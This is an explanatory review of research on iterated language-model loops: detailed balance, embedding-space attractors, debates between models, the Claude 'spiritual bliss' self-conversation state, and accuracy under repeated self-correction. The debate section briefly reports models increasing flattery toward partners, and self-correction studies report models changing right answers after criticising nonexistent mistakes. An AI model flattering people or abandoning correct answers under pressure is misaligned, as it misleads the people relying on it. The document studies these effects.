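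Detailed balance still holds if the model reads its input and prefers similar words. Let the probability of going from f to g be proportional to s(f, g) × q(g), where s is a similarity score that is the same in both directions. The long-run traffic from f to g is then proportional to q(f) × s(f, g) × q(g), which is the same when f and g are swapped. So the rule "pick a fairly common word that resembles this one" has an exact potential. Programmers have also written explicit rules that enforce detailed balance since 1953, when physicists introduced the Metropolis algorithm for simulating matter.

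The paper's explicit potential also resembles a list of rules. A search system using 16 models ran for 4,000 rounds to find a program that assigns a height to any formula. The best program checks whether the formula is syntactically complete, which functions it uses and how its parameters are arranged. This program may usefully describe which formulas the models tend to produce, but it doesn't show how they produce them.

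Transitions may also occur in both directions because the task is reversible, which is how Wang and colleagues explain the cycles in paraphrasing. If one word with a letter sum of 100 is a valid answer to another, the reverse is valid too. This doesn't guarantee the probability ratios that a potential requires, but it does allow the model to return to the earlier word. A task that only makes sense in one direction, such as carrying out the next step of a recipe, would be a more demanding test.

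The evidence for shared potentials is mixed. ATTITUDE has the lowest potential for both Claude and Gemini. But DISCIPLINE is only 0.6 higher than ATTITUDE for Gemini, while the paper reports a difference of 6.4 for Claude (the printed counts give 6.8). Wang and colleagues found better evidence of common preferences in paraphrasing. As other models repeatedly rewrote a text, their rewrites became more predictable to Llama-3-8B, which suggests that different models drift towards similar wordings. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the probabilities balance around closed loops.

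### Measuring irreversibility directly

As of December 2026, no other research group appears to have repeated the detailed-balance experiments. Related work suggests that irreversibility also occurs within a single text. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) assumes detailed balance to simplify a proof about models' written reasoning, but acknowledges that such reasoning doesn't generally satisfy it, since each step depends on the ones before. This argument is theoretical, and the proof also works without assuming detailed balance.

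Sagawa (2026), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models*, measured irreversibility using the ratio of the probability a model gives to a text to the probability it gives to the same text in reverse order. The average logarithm of this ratio is the *entropy production*. For a Markov chain in its long-run state, entropy production is zero under detailed balance and positive otherwise. In the unbalanced three-state example, it is about 0.017 per round, which is the net flow of 0.024 times the log imbalance of 0.69.

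When every token is reversed, the result mostly reflects broken grammar, because "book a is This" is improbable whatever the subject. Sagawa therefore also reversed the order of whole sentences. Five language models each wrote 100 short stories about a chain of events, such as a glass slipping, falling and breaking, and 100 sets of unrelated facts. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, then scored each text in both orders. Reversal tended to lower the probability of the stories more than that of the facts for all five models, but the difference was statistically significant for only three. With the larger Qwen3-4B-Base as the scorer, it was significant for all five.

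These results don't contradict those of Song, Cao and colleagues, who treat each finished word or formula as a state and ignore the order of the tokens inside it. A model can write each answer in a strongly one-directional way and still move between any two answers equally often in both directions.

The scoring method could also estimate the probability of returns that nobody has observed. If a loop goes from f to g and the model's token probabilities are available, researchers can give the model g as input and calculate the probability that it would write f. Wang and colleagues did something close to this when they measured how predictable each earlier paraphrase was from the later one. Scoring every pair in a triplet in both directions would give all six probabilities without waiting for rare moves to happen. This is harder for models that reason before they answer, because the probability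 of an answer is then a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it.

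## Trajectories in embedding space: convergence, drift and loops between two models

Edit distance can detect texts that nearly repeat, but it compares their wording rather than their meaning. To see how meaning changes during a loop, researchers turn each text into an embedding and track how this point moves through space.

### From sentences to points on a sphere

An embedding is a vector of several hundred numbers that a neural network, the *embedding model*, produces from a text. Developers train the model to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Tacheny scales each vector to length 1, so every text becomes a point on a sphere. Multiplying the numbers in matching positions of two vectors and adding the results then gives their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

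Raw cosine similarities are often high even for unrelated sentences, because embedding models tend to crowd their vectors into a narrow cone. Tacheny therefore converts each one using a rising curve fitted to human ratings of sentence pairs. The following made-up run skips that step and uses vectors of only two numbers:

| Round | Vector | Similarity to the previous text | Similarity to the start |
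|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | – | 1 |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.6 |

Each step is small, but the run moves steadily away from its start, so both columns matter.

*Dispersion* measures how widely a group of texts is spread. The group's centre is the average of its vectors, rescaled to length 1. Dispersion is 1 minus the similarity between this centre and the text furthest from it. It is 0.05 for rounds 0 and 1 together, and 0.14 for all three rounds.

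A *cluster* is a stretch of consecutive rounds in which each text is similar enough to the one before and the dispersion stays below a limit, with short runs of outliers allowed. Tacheny's experiments use a minimum similarity of 0.8, allow up to two outliers in a row, and try dispersion limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In the made-up run, rounds 0 and 1 form a cluster at a limit of 0.1, and round 2 joins them when the limit is raised to 0.2.

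Tacheny calls the centre of any cluster an *attractor*, even if the run later leaves it. In mathematics, an attractor normally also has to draw in trajectories that start nearby.

### Tacheny's three regimes

Tacheny sorts loops into three types, or *regimes*. A *contractive* loop eventually enters one cluster and stays there. An *oscillatory* loop alternates among a finite set of clusters. An *exploratory* loop has no stable attractor, and its movement is "unbounded or aperiodic".

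Movement on a unit sphere is bounded, because no two points on it are more than 2 apart. It can be aperiodic, but 50 rounds are too few to establish that a trajectory will never repeat. In practice, Tacheny classifies a run as exploratory if the clustering rule finds no clusters.

The experiment compared the loop that rewrote the music sentence with a second loop that started from the same sentence. Both loops used an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and replaced the previous text with each new output. The second loop's prompt asked the model to summarise the text in a sentence and then negate its main idea in an abstract way.

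| Over 50 rounds | Rewriting | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous text | 0.82 to 0.95 | Mostly 0.2 to 0.6, occasionally near 0 |
| Similarity to the start | Settles near 0.75 | Mostly below 0.2 |
| Clusters with a dispersion limit of 0.1 | 5 | 0 |
| Clusters with a limit of 0.2 | 2 | 0 |
| Clusters with a limit of 0.3 | 1 | 0 |

The two prompts clearly produced different kinds of movement, but it is less clear that the rewriting loop converged. With the limit at 0.3, one cluster covers the whole run. At 0.2, the run leaves its first cluster after round 18 and enters another at round 21. At 0.1, the last cluster ends at round 47, so by Tacheny's definition the run had not settled by round 50. One of the five small clusters spans three rounds, but two of those are outliers, so it contains only one text.

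Tacheny also reports that dispersion fell steadily from cluster to cluster. It fell from 0.177 to 0.150 at the middle setting, but it did not fall steadily at the finest setting, where the five values are 0.065, 0.040, 0.040, 0.097 and 0.080.

Contraction in the mathematical sense means that two runs get closer together as the same operator acts on both, so testing for it would require several starting sentences, not just one. Two versions of the music sentence might converge, but a rewriting loop that brought a sentence about music closer to one about tax law would be failing at its task.

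Tacheny concludes that the prompt, not the model, controls the regime. The experiment supports the claim about the prompt, but it used only one model, so it can't show that the choice of model doesn't matter. Geng and colleagues gave several models the same rephrasing instruction and found that they differed greatly in how much new text they produced.

### Cycles that look like convergence or wandering

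The printed texts of the negation loop alternate between two positions for the last 31 rounds, although Tacheny observed no oscillation. From round 20 onwards, every even-numbered text describes reality as fluid, subjective or chaotic, and every odd-numbered one describes it as fixed, objective or ordered, though the wording keeps changing.

The clustering rule can't detect a loop that jumps between two distant positions in every round, because a cluster has to be an unbroken stretch of similar texts. Such a loop would count as oscillatory only if it spent several rounds at each position before switching.

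Conversely, the rule can misclassify a cycle between near-paraphrases as a single tight cluster. If the two prologue sentences in Llama's greedy cycle have a similarity of 0.95, for example, each has a similarity of about 0.99 to their centre, so the dispersion is only about 0.01.

The two-step paraphrasing cycles that Wang and colleagues found would probably look like convergence too. Their comparison across two rounds also works with embeddings, as these made-up values show:

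| Loop | Similarity to the previous text | Similarity two rounds back | Result under the clustering rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats one text | 1 | 1 | Contractive |
| Alternates between paraphrases | 0.95 | 1 | Contractive |
| Alternates between opposite claims | 0.3 | 1 | Exploratory |
| Keeps moving to new topics | 0.3 | 0.3 | Exploratory |

Tacheny also overstates how far the negation loop moved, describing each round as landing in a "nearly orthogonal" region but reporting a distance of about 1.0 between successive points. Perpendicular unit vectors are √2, or about 1.41, apart. A distance of 1.0 corresponds to a raw cosine similarity of 0.5 and an angle of 60 degrees. A sentence asserting that reality is ordered contradicts one asserting that it is chaotic, but the two share a subject and most of their words.

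### What the loop keeps affects how stable it is

In a later study using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Kaplanski classifies a paraphrasing loop as oscillatory and a summarise-and-negate loop as absorbing, meaning it collapses into a narrow range of text. Tacheny had called similar loops contractive and exploratory, respectively. The two studies used different models, prompts and measurements, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting labels. The conflict suggests that the labels describe a whole experimental setup and can't be inferred from the prompt alone.

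Kaplanski separates the model from the context-update rule and compares three rules: *append*, *replace*, and a rule for dialogues that appends each new text with a speaker label.

To measure stability, Kaplanski ran pairs of loops from the same prompt for 30 rounds, inserted a passage partway through one loop in each pair, and checked where both ended. Kaplanski also grouped nearby embeddings into clusters.

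The twins are needed because sampling alone can send two runs to different places. In the main append setting, two undisturbed runs of the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. Disturbed runs differed from their twins in at most 67% of cases, so the insertion accounted for at most about 32 percentage points. The 35% figure also depends on the size of the clusters. If one cluster covered the whole space, no two runs could differ, and if the clusters were very small, almost all pairs would.

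Kaplanski disturbed replace loops by substituting an inserted passage for the model's output. The replace rule then made that passage the entire next state, so any loop would have lost its previous text, whatever the model did. Nearly every disturbed run ended in a different cluster, but given this procedure, that result does not show that replace loops are extremely fragile.

Kaplanski therefore ran another version in which the model could read the passage for one round, but its own output still became the next state. The share of replace loops that switched clusters fell to between 12% and 32%. The two procedures differed by 60 to 80 percentage points for replace loops but only 14 to 34 for append loops, where the earlier text remains in the state under both procedures.

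An insertion can also push a loop away for a few rounds without changing where it ends up. Kaplanski therefore counts a displacement as lasting only if the run jumps to another cluster at the insertion and is still outside its original cluster at the end. A stricter measure requires it to end in the same new cluster that it jumped to. Both depend heavily on how much history the append loop keeps:

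| Lasting displacement | Last 12,000 characters kept | Full history kept |
|---|---|---|
| Still outside the original cluster | About 36% for the longest passages tested, 400 tokens | About 50% at 400 tokens, 75–80% at 1,500 |
| Still in the same new cluster | About 16% | About 50% at 1,500 tokens |

In the clipped loop, the inserted passage drops out of the state within 10 to 15 rounds, so some of the loop's apparent stability comes only from losing that text. Kaplanski points out that, for the same reason, a clipped loop that has drifted is also harder to correct with a single intervention.

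Thirty rounds were too few for the strictest measure, the share of runs that stayed in the same new cluster. With full history, this share was 51% for 1,500-token passages, 32% for 2,000 tokens and 41% for 3,000. After another 50 rounds, the figures were 53%, 46% and 46%, and most of the dip had disappeared.

Kaplanski attributes about half of the original dip to timing. The main measurement embeds the last 4,000 characters of the running text, which are mostly the inserted passage immediately after a long insertion. The "new cluster" is then where the inserted passage itself falls in embedding space, so staying there isn't a good test of what the model did next.

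The definition of lasting displacement also doesn't subtract a baseline from undisturbed runs, although it requires a jump at the moment of insertion. All the experiments used OpenAI models, with GPT-4.1 nano used to check the GPT-4o-mini results. Even so, the comparison between clipped and full history is direct evidence that changing the update rule can change a loop's stability without changing the model.

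### Debates between two models

When two language models talk to each other, each one's output becomes part of the other's input, so the conversation is a single loop whose dynamics can depend on both models. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied such loops through 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, including school uniforms, zoos and the four-day working week. They told one side to support a proposal and the other to oppose it.

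The debates were either *self-play*, between two copies of the same model, or *mixed play*, between two different models. Ko and Geiping converted every reply into a vector of 384 numbers. They subtracted the average vector for each debate's topic so that the topic would not dominate the comparison. They then compared the final replies, or *endpoints*.

In self-play, each model's endpoints tended to occupy their own region, which Ko and Geiping call a basin. Their *basin separation score* is the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, divided by the average squared distance of the model's endpoints from their own centre. They interpret a score above 1 as separation, and all eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08.

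However, the score can't fall below 1, because it equals 1 plus the ratio of the rival's average squared distance from the model's centre to the model's spread. Suppose two models behave identically, each ending half its debates at −1 on a line and half at +1. Each has a spread of 1, and the squared distances between their endpoints are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2. The score is therefore 2, even though the models aren't separated.

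Grok 4.1, Nemotron, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below 2, but their endpoints may still be distinguishable from a rival's. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose endpoints vary least, is the nearest rival of all seven other models. A compact group can sit close to the centre of a wider one and remain distinct from it, and the score can't be used to separate this case from one where the endpoints are indistinguishable.

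The other evidence for model-specific regions is better, though modest. A *silhouette score* runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when points are closer to their own group than to the nearest other one. In a two-dimensional projection, Ko and Geiping found a score of 0.066 when they grouped the endpoints by model and −0.032 when they grouped them by topic. Models also separated when both sides had a neutral role, and repeated runs with different random seeds ended in similar places.

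This shows that models have characteristic ways of ending a debate. An attractor should also bring different conversations closer together, but between the first turn and the last, the spread across topics shrank for three models and grew for five. This comparison is doubtful because six models have exactly the same spread at the first turn. That turn is probably the shared opening statement, in which case the comparison leaves out the models' first replies.

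### Which model moves the other

Mixed play is more informative than self-play about how models influence each other. Ko and Geiping draw a line in embedding space between the places where two models end up in self-play, and measure how far each model moves along that line when the two debate each other.

Suppose model A ends at (0, 0) in self-play and model B at (10, 0). When they debate each other, A ends at (2, 8) and B at (5, 8). The gap has shrunk from 10 to 3, a *contraction* of 70%. A has moved 20% of the way towards B's usual endpoint, so its *partnerward pull* is 0.2, and B's is 0.5. A's *dominance* over B is B's pull minus A's, or 0.3. Both have also moved 8 units sideways, an off-axis drift of 0.8.

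Contraction averaged 23.6% across 17 pairs. It was highest, at 68%, for the pairing of GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano, and slightly negative for Grok 4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had the lowest average pull (0.27), and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest (0.67). Haiku's dominance was 0.54 over Nemotron, an Nvidia model, 0.51 over GPT-4o mini and 0.48 over Gemini 2.5 Flash.

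A positive pull doesn't prove influence, because random variation also produces one. Suppose A's endpoint changes from run to run and its partner has no effect on it. Unrelated variations are nearly perpendicular in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so we can represent A's self-play endpoint, B's self-play endpoint and A's endpoint in mixed play as three perpendicular vectors of length 1. The formulas then give a pull of 0.5 and an off-axis drift of 0.87. The measured off-axis drift averaged 0.82, and the models' average pulls ranged from 0.27 to 0.67.

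This happens because moving away from A's self-play endpoint partly counts as moving towards B's. Ko and Geiping calculated a random baseline of 0.75 for off-axis drift, using self-play endpoints from other topics. The same procedure would give a baseline for the pull.

Contraction doesn't have this flaw. In the example with perpendicular vectors, the gap between the two models' endpoints is √2 in both self-play and mixed play, so the contraction is zero. The average contraction of 23.6% is therefore better evidence that the models influenced each other.

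Random variation can also create a false asymmetry, because a model with more variable endpoints will appear easier to move. GPT-4.1 nano's endpoints varied the most of the seven models in mixed play, and it debated only one partner, so there is little evidence that it is the most malleable. The evidence that Haiku dominates Gemini is much stronger, because Gemini moved further even though Haiku's endpoints varied about four times as much. However, Haiku's dominance over Qwen 3.5 was only 0.04, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

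The movement corresponds to recognisable habits such as flattery, agreement and comments about the conversation itself, which a separate language model scored in each turn. In self-play, Haiku averaged 0.33 for comments about the conversation, almost three times the score of the next-highest model, Qwen 3.5. Other models also made more of these comments when they debated Haiku. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 were among the models whose partners used more flattery.

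Two models' replies can move closer in embedding space without the models reaching agreement. Ko and Geiping asked the models to rate their positions after each turn, and noted that the embeddings of Grok's replies for and against a proposal became similar while the stated positions stayed apart. In Tacheny's negation loop, too, embeddings reflected a shared subject more than a contradiction.

### Claude talking to Claude

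The best-known attractor in a conversation between models is described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), a report on the models' testing published at their release. Anthropic connected two copies of Opus 4 and gave them minimal instructions, such as telling them they had complete freedom.

In 90–100% of the conversations, the two copies soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They moved on to elaborate expressions of gratitude, and then to spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

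Ko and Geiping write that more than 90% of these conversations went through the whole progression. Anthropic's figure of 90–100% refers only to the turn towards consciousness and existence. For the spiritual ending, Anthropic says "most" and gives no exact percentage.

Anthropic counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji, although that emoji appeared in only 16.5% of transcripts. The counts show that the conversations shared vocabulary, but a few extreme transcripts can raise an average a lot.

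When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the spiritual phase. The pattern also appeared in automated tests that gave the model a specific task or role, including harmful ones, where about 13% of interactions entered the state within 50 turns. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the Anthropic researcher Kyle Fish, notes that it appeared even in conversations that began adversarially.

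### Newer models ended elsewhere

Anthropic returned to these conversations in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an independent summary of the results, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven Claude models. The most common topic depended strongly on the model:

| Model | Most common topic | Approximate share of conversations |
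|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

The 35% for Opus 4 is far below the 90–100% in the original card. The two figures probably measure different things, because a conversation can discuss consciousness without having it as its main topic. The opening instructions may also have differed.

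According to Section 7 of the same summary, 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent loops of discussion about the conversation itself, rather than in bliss or strings of emoji. The conversations still tended to become repetitive. Section 5 reports that spiritual behaviour also fell in Anthropic's automated tests.

Haiku 4.5's result fits what Ko and Geiping found. The model commented on the conversation far more than other models did, both when debating assigned topics and when it had no topic. Seeing the same habit in two quite different setups makes it more likely that the habit comes from the model.

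Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists interviews, task preferences and emotional expression among its welfare assessments, but has no separate section on self-conversations. Anthropic may still have run them. Without published results, it is hard to say whether these newer models' self-conversations have their own characteristic ending.

### Why the conversations converge

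One explanation is that two copies of a model amplify each other's small tendencies. Ko and Geiping attribute this idea to the writer Scott Alexander, who proposed that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive language.

Suppose each reply contains 1.2 times as much spiritual language as the one before. After seven replies there would be 3.6 times the starting amount, and after 30 replies about 237 times. Real conversations would reach a ceiling well before that, but a tendency too weak to notice in a single reply could still take over a long exchange. Compounding like this fits the finding that conversations ending after seven turns rarely reached the spiritual phase.

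Pairing Opus 4 with a model that lacks the tendency could test this account. If the second model returns only 0.8 times the spiritual language it receives, each pair of replies multiplies the amount by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so after 30 replies it has fallen to about half its original level. The pattern should therefore weaken, unless Opus 4 changes its partner's behaviour, as Haiku did in the debates.

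Amplification doesn't explain why the tendency was spiritual. Ko and Geiping trace another explanation to the blogger nostalgebraist and to research on models' personas. In this account, developers train a model to play a helpful assistant but leave much of that character's personality unspecified. With no human to assist, the conversation drifts towards whatever the training reinforced most. The differences between Claude models support this account, since the same kind of loop led to different topics after different training.

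The two explanations are compatible, because training could determine which tendencies a model has and the loop could determine how strongly they grow. Anthropic writes that the state emerged without intentional training for such behaviour, but training for warmth, curiosity or openness about consciousness could still have produced it as a side effect.

The setup may also have contributed. Two models with no task and no way to leave must keep producing text after they run out of things to discuss. An exchange of thanks is a normal way to end a conversation, and repeating it for another 20 turns could easily lead to ritual language and near-empty messages. The early endings support this explanation, but it is probably incomplete, because models in 13% of the task-based tests reached the same state even though they had something to do.

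The running transcript is another possible cause. Each copy receives the earlier replies as input, so spiritual language in one reply can influence all the later ones. Kaplanski's comparison of clipped and full history suggests testing this by keeping only the last few turns. The pattern should weaken if the accumulated transcript sustains it, but persist if each model's own tendencies do.

A more speculative explanation is that Opus 4 preferred this state. Anthropic reported the conversations as part of its research on model welfare. When it showed the transcripts to Opus 4, the model described them as positive and joyous and said that such conversations should continue. This is weak evidence of a preference, because a model can describe a passage as joyous without having steered the conversation towards it, and it might describe many other friendly exchanges the same way. The copies that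 could leave also stopped before the spiritual phase, which would be surprising if they had a strong preference for reaching it. Anthropic says it is unclear whether models' expressions of emotion have any connection to subjective experience.

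## Accuracy over repeated rounds of correction and feedback

An embedding can show that a loop has settled, but not whether the resulting answer is correct. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider only whether each answer is correct, which lets them predict how accuracy changes as a model keeps revising its own answers.

### A recursion from two probabilities

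In each round of this loop, the model receives the question and its latest answer, and answers again. Two probabilities describe a round: the *confidence level* (CL), which is the chance that a right answer stays right, and the *critique score* (CS), which is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right.

Let A(t) be the accuracy after t rounds. The right answers in the next round are the ones that the model keeps plus the ones that it repairs:

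A(t+1) = CL × A(t) + CS × (1 − A(t))

Suppose CL is 0.9, CS is 0.3 and the model starts with half its answers right. It keeps 45 of every 50 right answers and repairs 15 of every 50 wrong ones, so accuracy rises to 60%. Here are the next rounds, along with a run that starts higher:

| Round | Starting from 50% | Starting from 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 81% |
| 2 | 66% | 78.6% |
| 3 | 69.6% | 77.2% |
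| Limit | 75% | 75% |

At 75%, the model spoils a tenth of its right answers, which is 7.5% of all questions. It also repairs 30% of its wrong answers, which is another 7.5%, so accuracy stops changing. In general, setting A(t+1) equal to A(t) gives the limit

U = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

and the distance from U shrinks by a factor of CL − CS in each round. In the example this factor is 0.6, so each round removes 40% of the remaining distance.

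Accuracy can start above U and fall towards it, as it does in the right-hand column, although Yang and colleagues call U the "upper bound". Their appendix reports a real case in which Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell towards U when they prompted the model with "Are you sure?" U is a fixed point of the recursion and the stationary probability of "right" in a Markov chain whose only states are "right" and "wrong".

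Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, puts the same arithmetic as a break-even rule. A round raises accuracy only if

CS > (1 − CL) × A / (1 − A)

A round of correction leaves accuracy A unchanged when the share of wrong answers the model corrects is A / (1 − A) times the share of right answers it makes wrong. This multiplier is 3 at an accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. A model that makes 10% of its right answers wrong therefore breaks even at 75% accuracy if it corrects 30% of its wrong ones. At 95% it would have to correct 190% of them, which is impossible, so its accuracy must fall.

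### Tests over five rounds

Yang and colleagues estimated CL and CS from one round of revision, used them to predict the accuracy curve, and compared it with the accuracy measured over five rounds. They used eight models, including Llama3-8B and GPT-4 Turbo, and eight datasets covering maths, code, reading and general knowledge. Because of the cost, they ran only some of the 64 possible combinations, including GLM4-9B on all eight datasets and all eight models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

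In the plots, the predicted curves closely match the real ones, but the paper gives no numerical measure of the error. In another test, the researchers set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, and its accuracy always ended at about the same level. This is good evidence for a fixed point that doesn't depend on the starting accuracy.

CL and CS also stayed nearly constant from round to round for Llama3-8B, as the theory requires. But they would also stay constant if the model's chance of answering each question correctly barely changed, so this is convincing evidence for the theory only where accuracy changed a lot.

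### Where averaging over questions fails

The recursion is exact for a single question with fixed probabilities. For a whole dataset, it is exact only if the average rates also stay the same as the mix of right and wrong answers changes.

A made-up example, which is not in the paper by Yang and colleagues, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a model always keeps right answers. It repairs wrong answers to half the questions with probability 0.5 and never repairs the rest. If every answer starts out wrong, the first round repairs a quarter of them, so CS appears to be 0.25. With CL at 1, the recursion then predicts an eventual accuracy of 100%:

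| Round | Actual accuracy | Accuracy predicted from round 1 | Share of remaining wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 43.8% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 43.8% | 57.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 48.4% | 76.3% | 2.9% |
| Limit | 50% | 100% | 0% |

As the model corrects its answers to the repairable questions, the impossible ones make up a growing share of the wrong answers. Applying the recursion to each half separately and averaging the results gives the correct limit of 50%.

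Real loops show similar differences between questions. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* studied GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as they repaired their own programs. A failing program was 36 times as likely to recover if another first attempt at the same task had passed. The first revision produced 53% of the total gain. Of the programs that never recovered, about 38% stayed the same for all ten attempts when the model was given only the latest critique, compared with about 49% when it was given the full history.

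The mistakes that stronger models make may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) tested older models and found that GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors over three rounds, while a stronger DeepSeek model corrected 20% in the first round and then stopped improving. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. A low CS can therefore mean that a model makes few easy mistakes, rather than that it is bad at revising.

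Reitich tested how well final accuracy can be predicted when the mix of problems changes. One model solved arithmetic problems of five depths after seeing another model's worked solution. When all depths were equally common, a single pair of rates predicted final accuracy with an average error of 0.8 percentage points. When the problems all came from one depth, the average error rose to 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each depth reduced it to 3.8.

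### Revising without outside help

Early results on self-correction were mostly negative. Reitich reanalyses a 2024 result from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own work. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so GPT-4 must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, found no earlier work in which models succeeded at general tasks using only feedback they were prompted to give themselves.

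Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, ran one round of revision on 29 models with downloadable weights. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a causal-reasoning dataset. Two of the tests show why the starting accuracy matters so much:

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before revision | 17.4% | 89.3% |
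| Wrong answers repaired | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Right answers spoiled | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Accuracy after revision | 43.0% | 88.2% |
| Fixed point, if these rates continued | 65% | 87% |

The smaller model spoiled a far larger share of its right answers and still gained 25.5 points, because it had so few of them to lose. (The last row applies the recursion to Zhang's counts, since Zhang didn't run further rounds.)

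The wording of the correction prompt also affects accuracy. Zhang tested five prompts with 11 models on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it least, while forceful instructions to change the answer introduced more errors than they corrected.

Much of the accuracy lost in self-correction is lost when models find fault with correct answers. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a materials-science benchmark, self-correction by five models without a built-in reasoning mode made 342 answers worse and 233 better. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised a mistake that wasn't there.

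More capable models have lost less accuracy when revising their answers, but they have also gained little. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 difficult problems, including law essays and maths questions, and let them revise for up to five turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.3% and GPT-5 29.1%. Gemini gained 1.8 points over the five turns, and the other commercial reasoning models changed by between −0.8 and +2.6 points. Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers to competition maths problems, so the result depends on the task. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

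A more structured self-check seems to help models keep their gains. *BiVerify* (2026) describes a method for maths problems that combines forward and backward verification. Of 288 wrong answers that became right at some point, 261 were still right at the end.

Another option is to revise only some answers. Zhang trained a classifier to decide whether to request a revision, based on signals from the first answer such as the model's confidence. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when it always revised and 86.0% with the classifier. But on causal reasoning, always revising raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score from 56.1% to 83.7%, while with the classifier it stayed at 56.1%. Zhang describes the classifier results as exploratory.

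### What an external check changes

CL and CS each combine two different abilities. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) separates them for loops that revise an answer only if a check flags it. A wrong answer becomes right if the check detects the error and the model then repairs it. A right answer becomes wrong if the check raises a false alarm and the model then breaks the answer. So

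CS = detection rate × repair rate

1 − CL = false-alarm rate × breakage rate

The example's CL of 0.9 and CS of 0.3 could come from a check that detects half of all errors and wrongly flags 20% of right answers, with a model that repairs 60% of flagged errors and breaks half of the right answers it revises. With a perfect check, CS rises to 0.6 and CL to 1. Accuracy then rises from 50% to 80%, 92% and 96.8% over three rounds, although the model is no better at repairing errors.

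In the chemistry and materials tests, detection rates ranged from 19% to 94%, while repair rates were at least 80%. Detection was therefore the main bottleneck, but the software gave the model the correct reference value, which makes repair unusually easy.

A model can judge its own answers correctly most of the time and still make them worse overall by revising them. Suppose it detects 80% of its errors, wrongly flags 20% of its right answers, and gets half of its revisions right. If it starts with 50 right answers out of 100, one round corrects 20 wrong answers and spoils 5 right ones. If it starts with 90, one round corrects 4 and spoils 9. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) measured self-checks that were 70–87% accurate, and found that models got worse at recognising the right answers that remained in the loop. This may partly be a selection effect,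 since the answers a model accepts leave the loop and the doubtful ones stay.

Yang and colleagues simulated a perfect check by ending revision as soon as an answer was right. Accuracy rose above the old U, and they conclude that it would eventually reach 100%. But the made-up example with impossible questions also has a CL of 1 and never gets past 50%, so a perfect check guarantees only that accuracy can't fall. In the work that Reitich reanalyses, GPT-4 went from 191 to 195 right answers with such a check, correcting four of its nine mistakes.

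Telling a model that its answer is wrong gives it some information about the right one. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) did this on a four-option test and found gains over unaided reflection of 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.4 for GPT-4o, with three other models in between. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would correct a third of its errors on such a test, and all of them on yes-or-no questions, where only one option would remain.

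Detailed feedback has produced much larger gains. When Lee and colleagues told models which items on a marking checklist they had missed, Claude Opus 4.1's score rose from about 19% to 98.4% in five turns. The feedback came from the same checklist used for scoring, so the result shows that strong models can follow specific corrections, but not that they can find their own mistakes.

Programmers can often get detailed feedback automatically by running their code. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) fed error messages and failed tests back to four models on 32 problems that models often failed. All four improved, and the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, improved most consistently.

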